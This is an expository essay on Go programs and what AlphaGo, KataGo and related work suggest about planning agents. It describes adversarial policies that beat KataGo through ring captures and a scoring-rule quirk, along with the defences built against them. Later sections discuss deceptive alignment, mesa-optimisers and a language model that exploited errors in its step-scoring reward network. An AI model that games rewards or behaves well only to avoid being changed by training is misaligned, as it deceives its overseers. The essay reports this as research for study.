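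The low prior explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not why it made a mistake at move 79. By then Lee's stone was on the board, so every simulation started from a position that included it. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* quotes Hassabis's messages from the day, which place the mistake at move 79 and AlphaGo's detection of it at around move 87. AlphaGo therefore searched on four turns after the wedge (moves 79, 81, 83 and 85) before its estimate collapsed. The fault must have been partly in how it evaluated the positions that followed.

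David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, calls such errors delusions. During a delusion, the program misjudged the position, sometimes for tens of moves. DeepMind knew before the match that delusions appeared in about one game in five, so Silver predicted a 4–1 score.

AlphaGo's moves 87 to 101 were also poor, and the Go commentator David Ormerod described them as typical of Monte Carlo programs. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Once nearly every continuation loses, a sensible move that keeps the score close has a value near −1, while a crude threat may average slightly more because the opponent fails to answer it in some rollouts. This is probably why the play became strange. It is the same flaw as in the ten-reply example, where random opponents missed the one good reply.

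At the press conference, according to the news site beSUCCESS, Hassabis said that Lee's play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes. Silver later gave a fuller answer in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM. DeepMind had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and the trained AlphaZero judged all of them correctly without being trained specifically on them. When DeepMind repeated the training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. Silver advised trusting trial-and-error learning to find and fix its own errors.

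DeepMind already knew about the mistakes in all 100 positions. Correcting them is good evidence that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo, but it doesn't show how many unknown mistakes remained.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave looked for unknown mistakes in KataGo by training a second program, the attacker, solely to beat one fixed version of it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass.

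The attacker was trained much like AlphaZero, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. In its tree search, it used a form of the PUCT rule on its own turns and sampled moves from KataGo's policy network on KataGo's turns. The search therefore looked for moves that work against KataGo in particular, whereas ordinary search looks for moves that work against a strong opponent.

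An attacker with random weights would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very little, so the team first trained it against early versions of KataGo without search, then later ones, and finally increased how much KataGo searched.

The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. A human opponent would treat those stones as captured, but they count as alive under the Tromp–Taylor rules that KataGo was set to use. KataGo's policy network passed as if it had won, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker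 lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a very different attack. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. The attacker then closes in from outside until the ring has no empty points next to it, and captures the whole ring at once. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

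| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (with the passing correction) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (with the passing correction) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move, and 10 million simulations take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware.

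The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, and the attacker beats KataGo. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade in real games as players become more skilled, so it is surprising to find one that includes a player as strong as KataGo.

### Other programs and a human attacker

The same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against. These rates are low, but a player this weak should not win any games. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of those of its actual opponent.

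People were much better at transferring the method to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the rings himself. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

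Pelrine's wins show that a person can learn the attack from examples. It exploits a general error in how the program judges one type of shape, rather than a freak sequence of moves that only a computer could reproduce.

### Why self-play leaves the rings unseen

In self-play, both sides use the same network and share its mistakes. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the side that could attack it plays elsewhere. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and training reinforces the wrong estimate. Training would correct the error only if one side attacked a ring that the network rated as safe.

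Self-play seldom produces such an attack by chance. Suppose that capturing a ring takes ten moves that the network rates poorly, and that self-play picks each of them 5% of the time. All ten would occur about once in 10 trillion attempts, and none of these programs has played nearly that many games. The random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root of its search can bring in one neglected move, but the attack needs a series of them.

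Ideal forms of self-play approach a strategy that nobody can exploit, so Silver's confidence in trial and error has some basis in theory. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a network that learns from a limited sample of games. The closest test of AlphaZero itself supports this. In concurrent work cited by *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

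More search helps only partly, because averaging more of the network's estimates doesn't correct an error they all share. Search finds the danger once it can follow the play nearly to the capture, which is often too late to save the stones. Raising KataGo's simulations from 4,096 to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, but KataGo still lost most of the games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

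It is less clear why the network misjudges rings. KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional design caused the error. Each filter covers a small area, so the network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that test might fail on very large groups. Wang and Gleave's team compared KataGo's activations on a ring and on a nearly identical position in which a single stone broke the ring. The activations differed mainly in a few channels of one layer. Later training against the attack altered those channels in a similar way, so they are probably involved in the error.

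### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded quickly. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, so the network no longer had to find such positions by chance. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that ran only 32 simulations per move.

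The attacker then resumed training against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued into 2024. The second was a simulated arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained a copy of KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new copy. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, and trained it on games it played against itself. This program reached roughly the level of top humans at 32,768 simulations per move and won two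 of three games against professionals.

They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attacker's method | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's added positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
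| Nine-round arms race | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift in the first row is a new kind of blunder. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, planning to take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule prohibits. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo.

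In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attackers in the table to the training data. The May 2024 network had therefore trained on examples of both, but another attacker beat it with a larger ring.

The vision transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

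The arms race shows how narrowly the defences generalised. At 256 simulations, each defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. The attackers' rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. A person would find all of them about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one shape of ring helped the networks little against a new one.

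### Shin Jin-seo's win in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called it the first official series victory by a human over KataGo under the competition's conditions, which gave Shin a handicap of two extra stones at the start of each game. The handicap was worth about 18.5 points, and computer estimates put his chance of winning at 99% before KataGo had played a move.

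The time rules also favoured him. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

| Game | Result | Change from Shin's 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves | Lost the whole lead |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | Lost 14 points |
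| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | Lost 7 points |

KataGo gained ground in all three games. The last column isn't an exact measure of the difference in skill, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to avoid a risky fight. But it fits Shin's view before the match. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying that beating artificial intelligence in an even game is currently impossible.

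Shin won with good conventional play. In the second game he led KataGo into a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left the program less room for complications. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two at move 102, after checking that he had enough time to calculate the fight. He had studied KataGo for months. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones.

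Three games are too few to establish that two stones make the players equal. A player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 26% of the time. Shin himself said of games at this handicap, "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo". He also thought his result did not compare with Lee's single win over AlphaGo, which came in an even game.

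### Average strength and worst-case strength

The best human player needed a two-stone start to win two games out of three, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, could give a KataGo bot nine stones and win. These results measure different things. If p(o) is how often a program meets opponent o and w(o) is its win rate against that opponent, its average strength is

Σ p(o) × w(o),

and its worst-case strength is the lowest w(o) among all possible opponents. Suppose a program meets 1,000 opponents equally often, beats 999 of them every time, and wins 3% of its games against the last. Its average is 99.9% and its worst case is 3%.

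Elo ratings and matches such as Shin's measure something close to a program's average performance, because the opponents are trying to play good Go. An attacker searches for the program's worst performance. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack proves little, since a better attack might succeed.

A program may get stronger on average without improving much in the worst case. KataGo became far stronger between 2019 and 2022 without learning to judge rings of stones, because the opponents in its training never tested it on them. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to address this kind of gap. Tseng and colleagues suggest similar population methods for Go but did not test them.

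### Are these failures narrow and repairable?

A defender of these programs could reply that the failures hardly matter in practice. Go players played against KataGo and analysed games with it heavily for three years, and the team that attacked it knows of nobody who exploited the rings in that time. The attacker needed thousands of GPU-days and a copy of the program to practise on. Once the developers knew about the attack, they stopped it by adding a tiny share of extra training games.

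The reply is right about ordinary games, and about any single attack. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computation than finding it. In their arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The defences made new attacks harder too. The attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race program when that program used 512 simulations won only 4% when the program used 4,096, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% of its games with that much search.

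The results give much less support to the claim that the whole weakness can be repaired. New attackers beat all three defences, usually with another ring. The attacker that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks, including the one against the vision transformer. The gift attack shows that even completely fixing the weakness to rings would not have been enough.

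The tests cover networks only up to May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since, so they don't measure how exploitable the program was when it played Shin. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could consider about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If these were simulations, KataGo searched less per move against Shin than the May 2024 network did in the tests where it lost 56% of its games to the larger rings.

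Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences make attacks harder but not impossible, and that attackers have the advantage for now. They still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding those attacks takes a lot of computation, so they propose more efficient ways to generate varied attackers. They also propose training methods like the one behind DeepNash, which aim directly at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Finally, they suggest letting the program keep learning while people try to attack it, whereas every attacker described here had the advantage of practising against an opponent that did not change.

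## What do these systems show about planning agents in general?

At an event in Seoul in 2026, Hassabis described AlphaGo as an early example of an AI agent, according to The Korea Herald (2026). Lee Sedol, also on stage, said that AI can be a partner for humanity but people need to be careful not to lose control of it. AI safety researchers have used game-playing programs as evidence about AI agents since 2016. A game leaves out much of what an agent would encounter elsewhere, so the value of each lesson depends on which features of the game are also present in those other settings.

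### When only winning counts

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin in Go (DeepMind, *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game*, 2017). The margin doesn't show that the game was close, because AlphaGo's reward is +1 whether it wins by half a point or by 50. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), which describes a program built on AlphaGo's method, notes that AlphaGo and its successors choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by small margins.

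The program may give up points for two reasons. The first is that it trades them for a safer win. If a cautious move wins by half a point 99% of the time and an ambitious one wins by 20 points 95% of the time, their values are 0.98 and 0.90, so the program plays the cautious move. The second is that late in a won game, many moves are certain to win and have values close to +1, so the priors determine which one it plays. The program can then lose points without making the win any safer.

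During AlphaGo's match with Lee, professionals thought the early games were balanced or favoured Lee until late on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suspected that the boards only looked even and that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). People expect a strong player to build up visible territory, because for human players a lead and a win usually go together. Territory was not part of AlphaGo's objective, and Yudkowsky drew the general lesson that a strong search may drop any feature of a normal solution that its objective leaves out. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the even-looking games might instead be a quirk of Monte Carlo search.

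Later programs support the view that the objective matters. *SAI* (2019) traces AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to its win-or-lose reward. The SAI program estimates its chance of winning at different target scores, and in a test with human judges on the 9-by-9 board it made fewer inferior moves than Leela Zero. KataGo adds a term for the score to its reward. If x is the final margin, the program's search maximises the average of

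u(x) = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, and c was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps.

Suppose KataGo estimates that it will win by 10 points on a full-size board, with c set to 0.4. A win by 10.5 points is worth 1.01 and a win by half a point is worth 0.88, so KataGo would choose the larger win, even if trying for it carried a nearly 6% risk of losing by half a point. A program rewarded only for winning would never take that risk for extra points.

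The curve flattens for large margins, which keeps KataGo from playing for huge but unlikely gains. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* points out that rewarding the raw margin would cause this problem. A move that wins by 100 points one time in ten and otherwise loses by 5 has an average margin of +5.5, so a program that maximised the average margin would choose it over a certain win by half a point.

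### Means, ends and the edge of the board

AlphaZero gets no reward for holding pieces, yet its value estimates came to weigh them much as human players do. It also sacrifices pieces when doing so wins the game. Material in chess and territory in Go are therefore means to winning, which the programs learned to use without anyone programming them to. Yudkowsky compares this to a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI might make none until it had finished its research and taken control of all the matter around it, just as AlphaGo does not need an early lead.

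The comparison shows how a means can come before an end, but it's weak evidence that real agents would seek power. AlphaGo has at most 362 actions in any position, and each one places a stone or passes. Its search tree doesn't represent the human opponent, the computer or the electricity supply. The search can't find a plan to distract Lee or to stop someone switching off the machine, because no sequence of Go moves does either. We therefore can't infer from AlphaGo never doing such things what a similar search would do with a wider choice of actions. AlphaGo's pursuit of territory also doesn't show that it would seek money or computing power. Territory counts in Go because the rules award points for it, while the usefulness of money to an agent depends on its goal, its available actions and the results it predicts from them.

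The same limit applies to deception. An agent that hid its strength until it was sure of winning would be dangerous, and AlphaGo's seemingly close games resemble such behavior. Yudkowsky thought the resemblance was accidental, since AlphaGo probably had no model of human beings and played as though its opponent were another AlphaGo.

One lesson that seems to carry over is that strong optimisation follows the rule as written. The first attacker trained against KataGo won through a quirk of the scoring rules, because the researchers had rewarded it for winning under those rules and exploiting the quirk was the easiest way to win.

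Yudkowsky also proposed a way to predict a very strong program. When the program plays a different move from the one a human expert prefers, the expert should conclude that the program's move is better. He thought this held for the best chess programs, but after the fourth game he described AlphaGo as superhuman with bugs. The ring attacks on KataGo show that even a program far stronger than any human can have such bugs, since amateurs who know about the rings can see a danger that KataGo misses.

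### Could training produce a second objective?

AlphaGo's programmers wrote its search and chose what the search maximises. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a network that ran its own search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

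Training is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that earn more reward. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, its objective may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. In their example, a program is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and red walls, a program that had learned to look for red things would competently navigate to the walls instead of the doors.

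Their argument that training might favour such networks rests on the variety of situations a program faces. They measure optimisation in bits, the number of times one can halve the set of options. Picking one move out of eight takes three. Let P be the total optimisation that training can apply, N the number of situations that need different behaviour, and x the amount the network does for itself each time it runs. Building a network that can do x uses up f(x) of the training, and the remainder has to cover all N situations. The optimisation applied to each situation is then

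(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best value of x is 1, and training supplies nearly all of the roughly 500 bits per situation. With 60 situations, the best value is 30, and the network's own search supplies almost all of the 32 bits per situation. Without that search, each situation would get only 17 bits. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why a network might learn a general search when there are too many situations to prepare for individually.

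They give Go, chess and shogi as examples, because the best programs for these games already do much of their optimisation during play, using a search that people wrote. They thought a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

The evidence since 2019 only partly supports this. Chess transformers play very strongly in a single pass, and Leela's network represents some future moves. The Sokoban network learned to build and revise plans through ordinary reinforcement learning. It also has a memory that lasts from step to step, which Hubinger and colleagues had expected to make learned search easier. But researchers have not shown that the Leela or Sokoban network compares complete plans against an objective stored inside it, so neither clearly meets the definition. The chess networks are also an indirect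 test, since they learned from the output of hand-written search programs.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a hand-written search reduces the benefit of a learned one. But Leela's network learned to predict the results of a tree search, so any internal look-ahead that improves its predictions is useful, even though a hand-written search then uses the network's output.

Games offer a harmless example of two objectives that match in training but differ later. White receives a bonus called komi for moving second, and AlphaGo and its successors trained with a komi of 7.5 points. In training, a win for Black therefore always meant a lead of more than 7.5 points on the board. Many professional games use a komi of 6.5, where a Black lead of 7 points wins by half a point. A network that doesn't receive the komi as an input would still evaluate that position as lost for Black. *SAI, a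 Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* reports that these programs are unsuitable for games with a komi of 6.5.

KataGo's misjudgment of rings is closer to a mistaken belief than to a mistaken goal. Its value network wrongly predicted a win, and extra training on ring positions improved the prediction. A network with a different goal might predict a loss correctly and play the losing move anyway. This difference affects how to fix the error. Hubinger and colleagues note that a hand-written search guided by a network trained to predict reward avoids some causes of mismatched goals, although the prediction can still fail in unfamiliar situations. In KataGo, people can at least read the value estimate and see that it is wrong, whereas a network that searched internally might have no such number.

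Board games are also an unlikely place for a harmful second objective to appear. The reward measures exactly what the designers want, and a network that pursued anything else would lose games in training. The most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well because it has recognised that training would otherwise change it. A Go network receives only the board as input, so it has no information about its training. Hubinger and colleagues did not think that any system of 2019 produced dangerous optimisers of this kind, and the success of Go programs doesn't show whether more general systems could.

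### Amplification without a winner

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player by repeatedly training its network to imitate the better moves that the same network found with search. The day after DeepMind published the paper, Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed using the same loop to train safe systems. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is unclear how to write one that captures what people care about. But Christiano observed in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that the loop needs only a way to improve a policy.

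His method, iterated amplification, starts with a model A that can answer questions. To answer a hard question, the system calls A many times, for example to split the question into parts, answer each part and combine the results. Training then teaches A to give the combined answer directly, so the next round starts from a better model. If each round uses four calls and the imitation is perfect, one call after three rounds is equivalent to 64 calls to the original model.

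| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Network's move probabilities and value | Model that answers directly |
| Slow improvement | Monte Carlo tree search | Many calls to the model, working on parts of the question |
| Training | Predict the search's choice and the winner | Predict the combined answer |
| Outside check during the improvement step | The rules decide who won | None guaranteed |

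The hope is that if the first model has good intentions and thinking longer preserves them, the result will be more capable and still safe. Christiano did not think tree search would achieve this, because a search that maximises a simple goal in the real world would not preserve good intentions.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the comparison. In a comment below the post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play badly, which keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general. Suppose A is asked whether a bridge is safe and underestimates the force of the wind. If no other part of the question exposes the error, the combined answer contains it, and training teaches A to repeat it. KataGo's loop preserved a shared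 error about rings for years even though the rules decided every game, so a loop without such rules needs some other way to find its mistakes.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, published by MIRI, that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not be well-intentioned as a whole. If each part carries out one small step of a powerful optimisation method, it could be that no part understands the method well enough to tell whether it is doing harm. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought the imitation step would be the hardest to make safe, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee what kind of network it produces. Hubinger and colleagues later described this problem.

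### Three days of training and the speed of AI

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought one project might quickly pull far ahead of all the others, which they called "foom". Hanson expected gradual progress spread over many companies that share and trade their work. In October 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view.

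In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky makes three points. First, AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, so accumulated knowledge was less of a barrier than Hanson had supposed. Second, a single laboratory got ahead with a simple design and did not need specialised parts from other companies. Third, Go programs went from posing no real threat to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky concedes that Go is a closed system suited to self-play and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

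Hanson replied that the dispute was about systems with abilities as broad as the whole economy, and Go is a single narrow task. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. He argued that broad systems would need complicated combinations of tools, so one simple success was weak evidence about them. In an earlier exchange about AlphaGo, he had asked for data on many software projects showing that advances in AI come in larger jumps than advances elsewhere.

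Later game-playing programs give each of them some support. Yudkowsky was right that the method was general enough to work beyond Go, since AlphaZero used almost the same settings in three games. But AlphaGo Zero could learn without human knowledge partly because it had an exact simulator and could play millions of games in days, whereas AlphaStar played very badly when it trained without human games. DeepMind had a large lead in Go, but it didn't last long after DeepMind published the method. Two years later, Wu needed only a small fraction of the computation to train KataGo.

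Language models have since weakened Hanson's argument about complexity. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one network, trained largely with a simple reward for correct answers, that does well in mathematics, programming and science. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which built the network, also published its weights for anyone to use. That release fits Hanson's expectation that progress spreads, so whether a simple method can produce broad ability is a separate question from whether one company can keep a lasting lead.

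### A proof checker in place of the rules

Outside games, AlphaGo's method carries over most directly to mathematics. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove statements written in a formal language that a computer can check.

In formal theorem proving, a position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is one step of reasoning. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a first step might split the problem into the cases of n even and n odd. The proof checker accepts or rejects the step and works out what remains, just as the rules of Go determine the next position. When nothing remains, the proof is finished and certainly correct. A proof must cover every case, so a split is only as promising as its hardest case, much as minimax search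 scores a move by the opponent's best reply.

Theorem proving is only partly like a game. Self-play gives a Go program endless opponents at its own level, but a prover needs a supply of problems of suitable difficulty. The checker also tests a proof only against the formal statement, so a mistake in translating the original question can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An advanced version of Deep Think, a mode of Google's general model Gemini, reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Hassabis says Deep Think used an approach inspired by AlphaGo. That is a looser connection than AlphaProof's, and he doesn't say whether the approach included a tree search.

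### Why tree search did not scale for DeepSeek

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried an approach closer to AlphaGo's and reported that it did not work well. The company had its language model divide answers into steps, then used Monte Carlo tree search with a pre-trained value model to look for good answers. It trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that a Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, but a language model picks each piece of a word from tens of thousands, and an answer can contain tens of thousands of these pieces. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, which sometimes left it stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second reason is that the value model has to judge whether a half-finished argument will succeed, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one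 accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving. A related attempt, which rewarded individual reasoning steps, failed partly because the language model learned to exploit errors in the network that scored them.

The method that did work resembles the self-play refinement of the first AlphaGo more than it resembles AlphaGo Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program checks the final results. Each answer's reward r becomes

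(r − the average reward of the group) / (the standard deviation of the group),

and training makes all the steps of an answer more or less likely according to this number. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. As in AlphaGo's early training, good steps in a failed attempt share the blame. With this method, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

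During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative solutions. It may therefore do some of the exploration of a tree search in its text, as do the board-game models that write out their searches. Trying a second approach in writing is still very different from a search that visits thousands of positions and averages their values.

DeepSeek's report is evidence about only one attempt, and the company cautions that the failure doesn't rule the approach out. It also found that tree search can improve answers after training if a good value model is available. According to the same report, DeepSeek's successful method produced no meaningful gains on its smaller models and worked only on larger ones, so a method that fails in one setup may succeed in another.

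*DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into the training of a language model on problems with checkable answers. It chooses the next place to expand from among all the unfinished ends of the tree, whereas AlphaGo starts every simulation at the root. This lets DeepSearch move directly from a poor line to a more promising one elsewhere. The model then trains on correct, incorrect and incomplete solutions from the tree.

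### Experience beyond checkable tasks

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. In their view, imitating human data can't take a system far past what people already know. They propose agents that act over long periods and receive rewards based on measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a user's heart rate and sleep.

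AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for the first part of this argument, because it surpassed human play by learning without human games. It is weaker evidence for the part about rewards. AlphaGo could ignore territory without harm because its designers cared only about winning. Exam marks, however, are just a sign of learning, and an agent that maximises them might teach only what the exam covers. An agent with a heart-rate target might sacrifice something that its user values but nobody measured. Experience is also slow to gather outside a simulator, since no student can sit an exam millions of times.

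Hassabis makes the broadest claim for AlphaGo's legacy, writing in March 2026 that its search and planning techniques, combined with Gemini's models of the world and specialised tools, will be critical for artificial general intelligence. He also says the latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He runs the company that built all these systems, and he gives no measurements of how much the techniques contribute. DeepMind published tests of AlphaGo that removed the search and each network in turn. A similar test on Gemini would be much stronger evidence than his statements.

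His examples of success differ in how the system's output is checked. AlphaProof uses a proof checker. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms and found a new way to multiply matrices, can run the code it writes. The AI co-scientist has agents debate scientific hypotheses, and it produced the same idea about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. The researchers' experiments confirmed that idea, but no program can repeat those experiments thousands of times during a search.

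Hassabis thinks true invention would require a system to create a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy such as move 37. AlphaGo's method offers little help with this, because a search needs a score to maximise and nobody has written a rule for measuring how good a new game is.
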